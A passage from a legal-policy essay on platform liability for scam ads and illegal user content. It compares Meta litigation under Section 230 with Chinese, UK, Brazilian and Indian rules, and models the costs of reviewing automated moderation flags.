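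Baran, Kim and Halberstadter call that last step unprecedented in the Ninth Circuit and point out that Seeborg didn't need it, because a material contribution to the ads would have been enough. His ruling is most convincing for Advantage+ Creative, which can invent a false promise. It is less convincing where Seeborg, following *Forrest*, thought that optimising an ad's appearance could also cost Meta its immunity, because a better layout makes a scam more effective without making it any more false. Crowell & Moring's *The Pipe, Not the Posts* (2026) stresses that both rulings treated whether Meta contributed enough as a question of fact and set no fixed rule.

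On the same day, Seeborg dismissed *Suddeth v. Meta*, brought by people whose likenesses scammers had used in similar ads. According to Finnegan, they alleged that Meta had reviewed the ads and then targeted and delivered them to users. Seeborg held that Section 230 protected this conduct because the scammers alone had created the fraud, but he allowed the plaintiffs to amend their complaint. Meta thus kept its immunity in California, although it lost the exemption in Frankfurt because of how it distributes ads.

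### Meta's ad review as evidence of knowledge

After getting past Section 230, the plaintiffs in *Bouck* still had to satisfy California law, under which someone who aids a fraud is liable only if they know about it and give substantial help. Meta argued that it knew at most that some fraud was taking place on its platforms. Seeborg agreed that such general knowledge would not be enough.

But Meta screens ads before it runs them, and the plaintiffs said this was how it had learned of the fraud. Seeborg accepted that an ad's passing a routine review would often prove nothing about what a company knew. He thought these ads were different because they were "facially ridiculous". One showed Savita Subramanian, a senior Bank of America strategist, apparently offering free stock tips in a WhatsApp group instead of through her employer. The promised daily returns were three or four times what American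 shares earn on average in a year. If a jury found that such an ad had passed Meta's review, it could infer that Meta had actual knowledge of the fraud.

Meta answered that software had reviewed the ads. Seeborg found this "confounding", because Meta had chosen to use the software and could not claim that "it had no idea what was going on". He added that Meta might have known even earlier, when a scammer asked Advantage+ Creative for an ad combining a celebrity, a secret chat room and enormous profits.

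Few American judges have come closer than Judge Seeborg to holding that a company knows what its software has examined, and his reasoning drew criticism. Goldman (2026), in *Section 230 Doesn’t Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy*, complains that Seeborg touched on the question of when a machine "knows" something but did not think it through. Goldman adds that if the real charge was wilful blindness, Seeborg did not analyse that either. Tushnet objects that Meta had no specific knowledge of these ads, and that the ruling punishes Meta for using automated review when it might have used none.

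Like Jonathan Mance's dissent in *Quoine*, Seeborg's approach depends on what a person would have noticed at once. Its weakness is that Seeborg did not ask what the software had recorded. If the software gave the Subramanian ad a 2% chance of being fraudulent, Meta had examined the ad and learned nothing from it. If the score was 80% and Meta charged the advertiser extra, Tushnet's objection is much weaker.

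Arguing that anyone could see through the ads creates another difficulty, as Tushnet also noticed, because a fraud victim normally has to show that it was reasonable to believe the lie. Many scams are also more convincing. Kehl describes professional fakes with AI-generated videos and forged chats, which a reviewer might not recognize as scams from a quick look.

Seeborg did not have to resolve these problems, because on 11 June 2026 he dismissed *Bouck* under the Securities Litigation Uniform Standards Act of 1998, which bars many state-law suits over false statements about securities. The plaintiffs had avoided Section 230 by arguing that Meta helped write the lies. But that meant they were suing over Meta's own false statements, which had led them to buy shares, and the Act bars such a case under state law. In July another judge dismissed two similar suits, *Daigneau* and *Irving*, for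 the same reason.

Victims of fraud that does not involve securities would not face that obstacle. They might also sue for breach of contract, since the Ninth Circuit held in *Calise v. Meta* (2024) that Section 230 did not bar contract claims over scam ads (Goldman, *Ninth Circuit Does More Damage to Section 230*). A contract claim requires a promise, however, and in *Bouck*, Seeborg found that Meta's terms forbid users to post scams but do not commit Meta to stopping them.

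### Government lawsuits and what remains to be proved

The US Virgin Islands sued Meta in December 2025, the month after the first Reuters report. BNN Bloomberg's *Meta is sued by US Virgin Islands over ads for scams* (2025) notes that the complaint cites the report repeatedly. In May 2026, Santa Clara County sued Meta on behalf of all California residents under the state's laws on false advertising and unfair business practices. The county is seeking refunds for consumers, civil penalties and a court order to stop the alleged practices. The Next Web's *Santa Clara County sues Meta over scam ads on Facebook and Instagram* reports that the county also alleges that Meta let middlemen sell advertising accounts that were protected from enforcement.

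Because these governments are challenging a business policy, they do not need to show that Meta knew about a particular ad in quite the way a single victim might. Section 230 could still defeat their suits, as Goldman told American Banker about Santa Clara's.

The governments' figures also need checking against the documents. *Santa Clara County Counsel Files Landmark Civil Prosecution Taking On Meta’s Role* (2026), published by BLB&G, a law firm acting for the county, describes the $7 billion as Meta's annual "violating revenue". In the Reuters report, that term also covers illegal gambling and other banned ads, while the $7 billion comes from the higher-risk scams alone. The Virgin Islands Department of Justice's *V.I. Attorney General Files Lawsuit Against Meta to Protect Children* dates the 10% projection to 2025, but Reuters reported it for 2024.

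| Case | Stage | Meta's knowledge of the ads |
|---|---|---|
| Finanzfluss, Frankfurt | Judgment against Meta, not yet final in late September 2026 | Not needed to remove the exemption, because control was enough |
| *Forrest* | Exchange of evidence before trial | Not yet decided |
| *Bouck* | Dismissed in June 2026 | Plausibly alleged, never tried |
| *Suddeth* | Dismissed in March 2026, with permission to amend | Irrelevant under Section 230 |
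| Virgin Islands and Santa Clara County | Complaints filed | Alleged |

*Forrest* may be the first of these cases to produce better evidence than the Reuters documents, which mostly give totals and policies and do not show what Meta's systems had recorded about the ads that used Forrest's face. His lawyers can now ask for the fraud scores of the advertisers who bought those ads and the prices Meta charged them.

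## Liability for what a host could have detected

The fraud scores that Forrest's lawyers want would show what Meta's software found, but not what better software or more reviewers would have found. European and American courts rarely reach the question of what a host could have found, because their rules start from what the host knew or controlled. China, the United Kingdom, Brazil and India have each dealt with that question more directly, with very different results.

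### China: what a host should have known

Article 1197 of the *Civil Code of China* (2020) makes a host jointly liable with a user if the host "knows or should have known" that the user is infringing someone's rights and does not take the necessary measures. The earlier statute said only "knows". According to an article that the Washington think tank CSIS published in translation, the added words cover a host that should have known but did not. On that interpretation, a claimant can win without proving that any employee or program had detected the infringement.

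In 2012, China's Supreme People's Court set rules for deciding when a host should know of copyright infringement. Under its *Interpretation Concerning Some Questions on Concretely Applicable Law*, judges may not find a host at fault merely because it did not inspect its users' uploads. They also may not find fault if the host proves that it used "reasonable and effective technological measures" and that the infringement was still difficult to discover.

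These rules favour a host that scans. A host is not at fault merely because it lacks scanning software, but under Article 9, judges should consider whether it took reasonable steps to prevent infringement, how famous the work is, how obvious the infringement is, and what capacity to manage information the host ought to have. A site that checks nothing while its users post a hit drama the day after it airs would do badly on most of these points, while a site with a good matching system has a defence if it misses one heavily altered copy. American law gives hosts nearly the opposite incentive, since Apple had no duty to report abuse images it had never looked for.

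The 2012 rules also require more care from a host that profits from particular works, for example by selling advertising tied to one film. Ordinary advertising fees do not trigger this requirement. If a host puts a hit film on its main page, judges may find that it should have known about the infringement. In New York, by contrast, Vimeo kept its protection from liability even though its staff had promoted some of the videos.

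For libel and privacy, the Supreme People's Court (2014) listed similar factors for deciding whether a host "knew", including "the technological possibility" of preventing the infringement, how many people viewed the post, and whether the host ranked or recommended it "through manual or automatic means". Technical possibility is odd evidence of what a host knew and fits the Civil Code's "should have known" better. In Ms Novak's case, the network's feed had shown the post to 100,000 people, which would count against the network. But judges must also consider how clear the infringement was, and no software could have detected that the accusation was false.

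A Beijing court applied the copyright standard to recommendations in *iQIYI v. ByteDance*. Users of ByteDance's Toutiao app had uploaded clips of the television drama *Story of Yanxi Palace*, and the app's algorithm recommended them. iQIYI, which held the online rights, sent warning letters that did not give the clips' web addresses. According to the CSIS article, the court still found that ByteDance had the "conditions, capabilities, and reasonable grounds to know" of the infringement, given the drama's popularity, the number of views and the way the algorithm worked. It awarded iQIYI 2 million yuan, a quarter of it for legal costs. Under *Viacom*, letters like these would probably have given a host only general knowledge of infringement.

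ByteDance had taken some measures, but the court judged them by their results, and many clips had appeared after the company said its copyright controls began. The court also reasoned that, although a recommendation algorithm may not recognise what a clip shows, ByteDance could still have limited the range of videos it recommended, or reviewed those already in circulation. It could therefore be at fault for how it ran the system even if it could not identify each clip automatically.

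Mondaq's *Chinese court decision strongly reinforces copyright secondary liability* describes a similar ruling against the video site Bilibili, which could not defend itself by saying that users had uploaded the pirated programmes, because it was helping to distribute them. Yet Chinese courts rarely hold platforms jointly liable, according to Wu and Li's *Rules for determining civil liability of online platforms for IP infringement* (2026). Rights holders often sue a platform to get something removed, or to bring the case before a convenient court, and drop the claim once the link is gone, so the rarity of joint liability does not prove that the standard is lenient.

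Wu and Li also describe a case in which a company called Solta complained twice to Baidu about a video that labelled its official account counterfeit. Baidu refused to remove the video, and Solta sued for an apology and 50,000 yuan. The Guangzhou Internet Court found that the video had not unlawfully harmed Solta's reputation, so Baidu owed nothing for leaving it up. A host that rejects a doubtful complaint is therefore not liable if a court finds the content lawful, but it has to decide before it knows how the court will rule.

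### The United Kingdom: reasonable grounds to infer

The UK's Online Safety Act 2023 refers expressly to judgments made by software. When a service's compliance system has to judge whether content is illegal, section 192 requires the provider to use "all relevant information that is reasonably available" to it. What is reasonably available depends partly on the provider's size and capacity, and on whether human moderators, automated systems or both make the judgment.

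Under the UK's Online Safety Act, a provider must treat content as illegal if it has "reasonable grounds to infer" that every element of an offence is present, including the offender's state of mind, and no reasonable grounds to infer that a defence may succeed. In its *Volume 5 illegal harms consultation*, Ofcom, the regulator that enforces the Act, interpreted this as a duty to take such content down.

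Unlike Article 6 of the DSA, section 192 makes clear that a provider can make a judgment through software alone. It sets no percentage threshold for reasonable grounds. A flag that is right 86% of the time would probably provide reasonable grounds if nothing else suggested the item was legal, while a flag from the group in which 3.4% of items are illegal would not. The reference to automation could help either side, because software can use a user's whole posting history in seconds, which makes more information available, but may lack context that a moderator would look up.

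Section 192 would not help Ms Novak much, because it concerns criminal offences and fraudulent advertisements, while libel in England is a civil wrong. The Act also leaves enforcement to Ofcom and gives victims no claim for damages.

The duty to detect comes from codes of practice, in which Ofcom recommends measures for particular kinds of service. A provider that follows the codes counts as complying with the duties they cover, though it may choose other means. The government's *EM to Draft Amendments Illegal Content Codes* notes that the codes already recommended detection technology for child sexual abuse material. In May 2026, Ofcom's *Statement* (2026) added hash matching for intimate images shared without consent, and in September Ofcom (2026) warned companies that they had only weeks left to comply. The remaining decisions came in Ofcom's *Statement* (2026) of 16 November, which still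 has to go through Parliament.

| Content | Method | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Known child abuse images | Hash matching | Already recommended; November decision covers more services |
| New child abuse images | Technology that can detect unidentified images | Decided in November |
| Intimate images shared without consent | Hash matching | Decided in May |
| Terrorist content | Hash matching | Decided in November |
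| Fraud and illegal suicide content | Automated detection | Proposed in June 2025; not among the main decisions announced in November |

Ofcom has mostly acted first on files that a person has already judged, where software only has to find copies. New abuse images are the exception, but few of them have a lawful context. Detecting fraud requires a fresh judgment about each item. Ofcom plans to consult in spring 2027 on technology for a wider range of harms.

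British law also allows accuracy standards for scanning tools to be set in advance. Under a separate power, Ofcom can issue a Technology Notice requiring a provider to use accredited software against terrorist or child abuse content. In May 2026 Ofcom advised the government on minimum standards of accuracy. Once ministers approve and publish the standards, Ofcom or a body it appoints must set up a process for accrediting tools that meet them. Providers would then know the required standard before a problem arose, whereas a Chinese host learns it from a court's ruling.

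Telecompaper's *Ofcom publishes proposals to tackle scam adverts and improve user-to-user platform safety* reports that Ofcom also consulted until 2 October on requiring large companies to tackle paid scam advertisements. Fines can reach £18 million or 10% of global revenue, whichever is greater. Ten percent of Meta's 2024 revenue is about $16 billion, far above the $1 billion in fines that Meta anticipated in its leaked documents.

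### Brazil and India

Article 19 of Brazil's internet law of 2014, the Marco Civil da Internet, generally made a host liable for users' posts only if it disobeyed a court order. In June 2025 the Supreme Federal Court held by eight votes to three that this protected people's rights too weakly. Until Congress passes a new law, the host's position depends on the kind of content:

- For most illegal content, a host can be liable if it does not act after a complaint.
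- For offences against a person's honour, such as defamation, a claimant still needs a court order before the host is liable.
- For paid advertisements, boosted posts and artificial distribution by bots, the court presumes the host liable even without a complaint. The host can escape by proving that it acted diligently and within a reasonable time.
- For a list of very serious content, including child sexual abuse and terrorism, a host is liable for a "systemic failure" to prevent or remove it.

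A systemic failure means that the host did not adopt adequate measures, judged by the state of the art for its kind of service. A single illegal item that gets past the host does not prove such a failure, and the court said it was not imposing strict liability. If Finanzfluss had sued in Brazil over paid fakes, it would not have needed to show that Meta knew about them or had ranked them. Meta would have had to prove its own diligence, and to do that it would probably have needed the same fraud scores that other claimants are trying to obtain. Ms Novak would be worse off in Brazil than in Europe, because her complaint alone would not expose the network to damages.

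India has gone furthest in limiting what counts as a host's knowledge. Under Section 79 of its Information Technology Act, a host loses its protection if it does not remove illegal material after gaining "actual knowledge" of it. In *Shreya Singhal v. Union of India* (2015), the Supreme Court read those words to mean knowledge of a court order, alongside the statute's separate provision for government notifications. The judges did not think that companies such as Google and Facebook could decide which of millions of requests were legitimate. On this reading, neither an automated flag nor a private complaint counts as actual knowledge, so a host could record that a post was 99% likely to be illegal and keep its protection until an official or a judge intervened.

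India's rules that took effect in February 2026 kept this principle but cut the time for obeying an order from 36 hours to three. They also require large social networks to ask users whether an upload is AI-generated and to use technical measures to check the answer. These networks must therefore try to detect artificial origin, which software might be able to identify, while the state still decides what is illegal. The three-hour limit could lead platforms to delete content when in doubt, which is why France's Constitutional Council struck down short removal deadlines in 2020 (van de Kerkhof, 2025, *To Host or Not to Host*).

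### Four rules and a million flags

The classifier in the earlier example flags 1,094,000 items a day, of which 95,000 are illegal, and misses another 5,000 illegal ones. Suppose human review costs $0.50 per item and is always correct, and an illegal item does $100 of harm if it stays online. Reviewing every flagged item then costs $547,000 a day and prevents up to $9.5 million of harm.

Under a negligence rule, a host is liable if it omits a precaution that costs less than the harm it would probably prevent. American lawyers call this the Hand formula, after Judge Learned Hand. Reviewing the flags easily meets that test here, even for the 1,024,010 doubtful ones. Of these, 3.4% are illegal, and reviewing them all costs about $512,000 and prevents $3.5 million of harm. At these prices, review is worthwhile for any item with more than a 0.5% chance of being illegal.

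Whether a careful host would review doubtful flags depends on the type of content. If the items were insults that did $10 of harm each, a doubtful flag would represent 34 cents of expected harm, less than the cost of reading it, so a careful host would review only the flags above the strict threshold. A negligence rule can therefore treat two flags with the same score differently, which is hard to do under a rule based on knowledge.

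If every flag counted as knowledge, a host could avoid reviewing flags by switching off its scanner and acting only on complaints, as under a notice rule. Suppose people report 20,000 of the 100,000 illegal items each day. Reviewing those reports costs $10,000, and the other 80,000 items do $8 million of harm.

The host's other cheap option is to keep scanning and delete every flagged item unread. If each of the 999,000 lawful items flagged each day is worth $1 to its author and readers combined, authors and readers lose $999,000 a day.

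| What the host does | Cost of review | Harm from illegal items left online | Value of lawful items deleted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acts only on reports | $10,000 | $8,000,000 | $0 | $8,010,000 |
| Reviews every flag | $547,000 | $500,000 | $0 | $1,047,000 |
| Deletes every flagged item unread | $0 | $500,000 | $999,000 | $1,499,000 |

Reviewing every flag is best overall, but deleting every flagged item is cheaper for the host. If an ordinary item earns it one cent, deleting 999,000 lawful items costs it only $9,990, about a fiftieth of the cost of review. A negligence rule also fails to make the host choose review if the host owes care only to victims, because deleting everything protects them as well as reviewing does. For the host to choose review, it would have to pay about 54 cents for each lawful item it wrongly deleted. If only one user in a hundred complained, it would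 have to pay about $54 per complaint.

Under strict liability the host pays for every illegal item, however careful it was. Switching off the scanner would no longer reduce its liability, and the host would have a reason to improve its classifier, since each additional illegal item it caught would save it $100. But it would also pay $500,000 a day for the items nobody could find. With review, its costs would be $1,047,000 a day, while 100 million uploads at one cent each would bring in $1 million. It would lose money unless it deleted flagged items without review or closed. The service's lawful uploads are worth nearly $100 million a day to its users, but the host earns only a small part of that value. Making it pay for all the harm can therefore shut down a service that does far more good than harm.

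These results depend on the invented prices. Reviewers make mistakes, a deleted post may be worth much more or less than $1, and nobody can reliably estimate the harm from a hateful post in dollars. A court applying a negligence rule would have to estimate all of this, and hosts would dispute its estimates.

### Economic models and evidence of over-removal

Miriam Buiten, Alexandre de Streel and Martin Peitz (2020), whose analysis van de Kerkhof summarises, start from the premise that a host has a conflict of interest, because it may want to act against illegal content but also profits from it. They argue that a company that benefits from exchanges in a space it governs should bear responsibility if its business model causes harm. That supports making hosts pay for some moderation, but it does not show how much they should pay for.

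Xinyu Hua and Kathryn Spier's *Holding Platforms Liable* presents a formal model of a platform that connects users with safe and harmful firms. If victims can recover their full losses from the firms, harmful firms stay away, and platform liability is unnecessary. If the firms cannot pay, making the platform liable may lead it to raise the price of using the platform, which deters harmful firms, and to spend more on finding and removing them. The best level of liability may be less than the full harm, and it depends on how much competition the platform faces and whether the victims are its customers or bystanders.

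The model fits scam advertisements quite well. The fraudsters behind the Finanzfluss ads were almost impossible to trace, and Meta's penalty bids resemble the model's price increase. The model fits user posts less well. Gellert and Wolters point out that people who post illegal content are also often anonymous or unable to pay damages. But most users post for free, so a network cannot discourage libel by raising its price. It would have to rely on removal and risk removing the wrong posts.

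In the simplest studies of whether hosts remove lawful content to avoid liability, researchers sent them invalid complaints. In 2004 Sjoera Nas of Bits of Freedom, a Dutch digital rights group, had a long out-of-copyright text by the nineteenth-century author Multatuli placed with ten internet providers. She then complained in the name of an invented copyright society, and seven providers removed the text. In 2011 Rishabh Dara, working with India's Centre for Internet and Society, sent flawed notices to seven services, and six removed more than the law required. His study predates *Shreya Singhal* and helps to explain why Indian critics wanted removal to require a court order. Both samples are tiny, and the providers may have been careless rather than afraid of liability. But the researchers knew that the complaints were invalid, which is much harder to establish in a large study.

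In *Notice and Takedown in Everyday Practice* (2016), Jennifer Urban, Joe Karaganis and Brianna Schofield examined 1,826 copyright requests, drawn at random from more than 108 million in a public archive. About 4.2% targeted material that plainly did not match the copyrighted work, and 28.4% had features that raised doubts about their validity. Most of the requests came from automated systems and went to Google's search engine. The figures measure how often automated systems send faulty requests, but not how often Google complied with them.

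In a 2024 study, researchers at The Future of Free Speech, a think tank, collected comments from large Facebook pages and YouTube channels in France, Germany and Sweden, checked later which had disappeared, and had legal experts assess those. Between 87.5% and 99.7% of the deleted comments were lawful, depending on the country and the platform. The study cannot isolate the effect of liability, because page owners and commenters also delete comments, and hosts may enforce rules stricter than the law. None of the four studies tested a rule under which an unread flag makes a host liable, but they give little reason to expect hosts to leave doubtful posts up.

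### Should the ability to detect be enough?

Van de Kerkhof makes a strong case for giving more weight to what hosts can detect. Platforms now send the European Commission about 10 billion moderation decisions every six months, most of them automated, and boast about how well their systems work. He asks whether a host that chooses not to use such tools should be liable for negligence. Without such liability, a company can save money by staying ignorant of what its users upload, while the people those users harm suffer the consequences.

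The usual objection to a capability standard is that automated detection has improved but is still not good. Van de Kerkhof himself opens with Meta's apology in February 2025, after a fault in its automated moderation filled Instagram users' video feeds with violent and sexual material. Fewer people would notice a fault that deleted lawful posts. Lenka Fiala and Martin Husovec found in a laboratory experiment that participants playing hosts removed too much, and that they did better when users could take mistakes to an outside body at the host's expense. A capability standard would be easier to defend if it included such a remedy.

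In Europe, Article 8 of the DSA is a further obstacle. Van de Kerkhof accepts that too broad a duty of care would in practice force hosts to monitor everything. The advocate general in *YouTube and Cyando* rejected liability for what a diligent host would have found, and told courts to consider "what it really knew" instead. The e-Commerce Directive's preamble allowed states to impose duties of care to detect certain illegal activities, but the DSA omits that passage. A court could still expect more of a host that already knows about one violation. Advocate General Jääskinen suggested in *eBay* that repeated infringements of the same trademark might count as one continuing activity, which the marketplace should then know about.

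Privacy is a more serious objection for files that people never meant to publish. The Hand formula compares the cost of review with the harm to victims, and leaves out the loss of privacy for the millions of people whose private photographs the software examines. If a court valued that loss at five cents per upload, scanning 100 million uploads a day would add $5 million to the daily cost. Scanning would still be worthwhile if each illegal item caused $100 of harm, but not if it caused $50. The best reply is to limit the standard to public posts and advertisements. The Brazilian court left private messaging under the old rule, and the Online Safety Act does not let Ofcom's codes recommend scanning private communications, although Ofcom can use a Technology Notice to require scanning them for child abuse material.

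Small hosts could not match Meta's systems, and Gellert and Wolters warn that added responsibilities may threaten the viability of new and small services. A properly applied negligence rule already takes a host's limited means into account. Suppose a hobby forum receives 2,000 uploads a day, two of them illegal, and suitable software costs $500 a day. The software would prevent about $190 of harm a day, so the forum could reasonably do without it. Section 192 also takes account of a provider's size and capacity. But a forum that would win its case might still be unable to afford the trial, so an exemption for hosts below a fixed size would protect it better than a flexible standard.

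Even under a demanding standard, the network would not be liable for hosting the first copy of the accusation against Ms Novak before she complained, because no scanner could have recognised it as false. The network could be liable for copies that appeared after a convincing complaint, since software can find many of them.

### Duties over systems

Several reformers would judge a host by how it runs its service rather than by how it handled each post. Danielle Citron and Benjamin Wittes would limit Section 230 immunity to hosts that take reasonable steps to prevent unlawful uses of their services. Such a host would stay immune even for an illegal post it missed, but one that ignored its scam flags for months could lose its protection. However, "reasonable" would have to cover everything from terrorist videos to restaurant reviews, and a host might learn what the word required only after years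 of litigation.

*Rebooting Internet Immunity* (Dickinson, 2021) instead proposes barring any claim that would force a host to moderate content, while allowing claims over harm that the host could prevent in other ways, such as by redesigning its app. Plaintiffs could sue Twitter over its badly designed reporting form, but not Meta for reviewing too few flags. This would protect speech better than a general duty of care. However, Dickinson justifies the bar by the burden of reviewing content, which also concerned the judges in *Zeran*, and software has since reduced that burden. His proposal would also let a host ignore a scanner that was nearly always right.

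Van de Kerkhof would deny the liability exemption to hosts that neglect duties the DSA already imposes, such as providing a workable reporting system and, for online platforms, suspending users who frequently post manifestly illegal content. The DSA's preamble makes this difficult because it treats due diligence and liability as separate questions, and Article 54 gives people a separate right to compensation for breaches of the regulation. His argument is strongest for the reporting system, since a host that blocks complaints blocks the main way it would lose its exemption.

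When a host's duty concerns its systems, an individual victim has more difficulty proving that a breach caused her loss. If a host unlawfully failed to use a scanner that would have caught 95% of scam ads, a victim can say that it would probably have stopped the one that cheated her. If the best available scanner catches only 40%, each victim can show only a 40% chance that it would have done so. The ordinary civil test requires her to prove that the failure more likely than not caused her loss, so every victim would lose, even though the failure caused 40% of the total harm. A court could award each victim 40% of her loss, but many legal systems allow such awards only in special cases. A regulator such as Ofcom can fine the host without proving which victims would have escaped harm, but the money goes to the state.
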